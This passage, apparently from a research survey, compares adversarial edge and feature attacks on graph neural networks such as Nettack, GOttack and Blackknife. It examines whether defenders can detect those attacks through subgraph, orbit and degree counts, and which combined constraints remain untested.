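| Pubmed | 20.1% | 25.0% |
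| BlogCatalog | 3.3% | 2.5% |

The preference is very strong on Polblogs and clear on Cora and Citeseer, but slight on Pubmed and absent on BlogCatalog. These figures don't support Alom and colleagues' claim that the strategy is universal.

On Polblogs, Nettack's preference for this group of nodes might help a defender. If the group's nodes have no more than the average degree, flagging every edge that touches one would catch nearly all of Nettack's first additions and wrongly flag at most 19% of the clean edges. However, the defender would have to find the group in the altered graph, where the new edges have changed some orbit counts. An attacker could also switch to nodes with other common orbits, though Alom and colleagues found that attacks restricted to other groups were weaker.

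*GOttack* reports that its targets' degree, clustering coefficient and two centrality measures did not differ significantly from those of nodes under other attacks. This doesn't show how much its edits change subgraph counts. To assess detectability, the targets would need to be compared with clean nodes. If all the attacks raise a target's degree by the same amount, they will look alike when compared with each other but may still be easy to detect.

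### Attacks on features alone

An attacker who edits features instead of edges does not change any count that ignores features. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derived the most damaging feature change for a GCN that does not set negative entries to zero. It shifts all nodes' features in the same direction, which depends only on the learned weights. The size of each node's shift is proportional to √(d+1), where d is the node's degree, so a node with 15 neighbours gets twice the shift of a node with three.

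The result means that even a complete list of structural counts can't rule out tampering if the attacker can also change features. Changing features can alter counts of trees with features, though, and a defender could compare the features directly. The result gives no lower bound on how much edge edits must change a triangle or path count, because the derivation keeps the edges fixed.

### Combinations without a measured cost

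Each of Jo and colleagues' adaptive attacks targeted a single whole-graph statistic and cut it by 64% to 100%. No experiment discussed here required an attacker to hold several subgraph counts fixed at once and then measured how much the attack still damaged the classifier.

Degrees and triangles are the most obvious pair of counts to test together. Cora has enough available exchanges that an attacker could probably hold both fixed at every node, but these exchanges may not mislead a classifier as much as unconstrained edits from Metattack or PGD. The answer could easily be different on a dense graph, where most edges close triangles.

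Keeping the four-cycle count unchanged as well should make the attacker's task harder. If the degrees at the two ends of an edge are unrelated, unjoined pairs of papers in Cora have roughly ten times as many three-edge paths between them as two-edge paths, so a new edge is much more likely to create a four-cycle than a triangle. The attacker could still try to balance gains against losses in the graph's total count. Balancing them at every node would be much harder, and preserving each node's 73 orbit counts would be harder still.

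It is also unclear how much an attack is weakened by keeping both structural counts and feature similarity normal. Blackknife comes closest to testing this. It fixes the target's degree and penalises new neighbours whose features are less similar than those of the neighbours they replace. A heavier penalty lowered the attack's success rate on the film graph, but the trade-off was less regular on the graph of computer-science authors. Neither experiment limited changes to triangles or cycles. In a citation graph like Cora, an attacker can find millions of exchanges that leave degrees and triangles unchanged, so the feature similarity of newly linked papers may be harder to keep normal.
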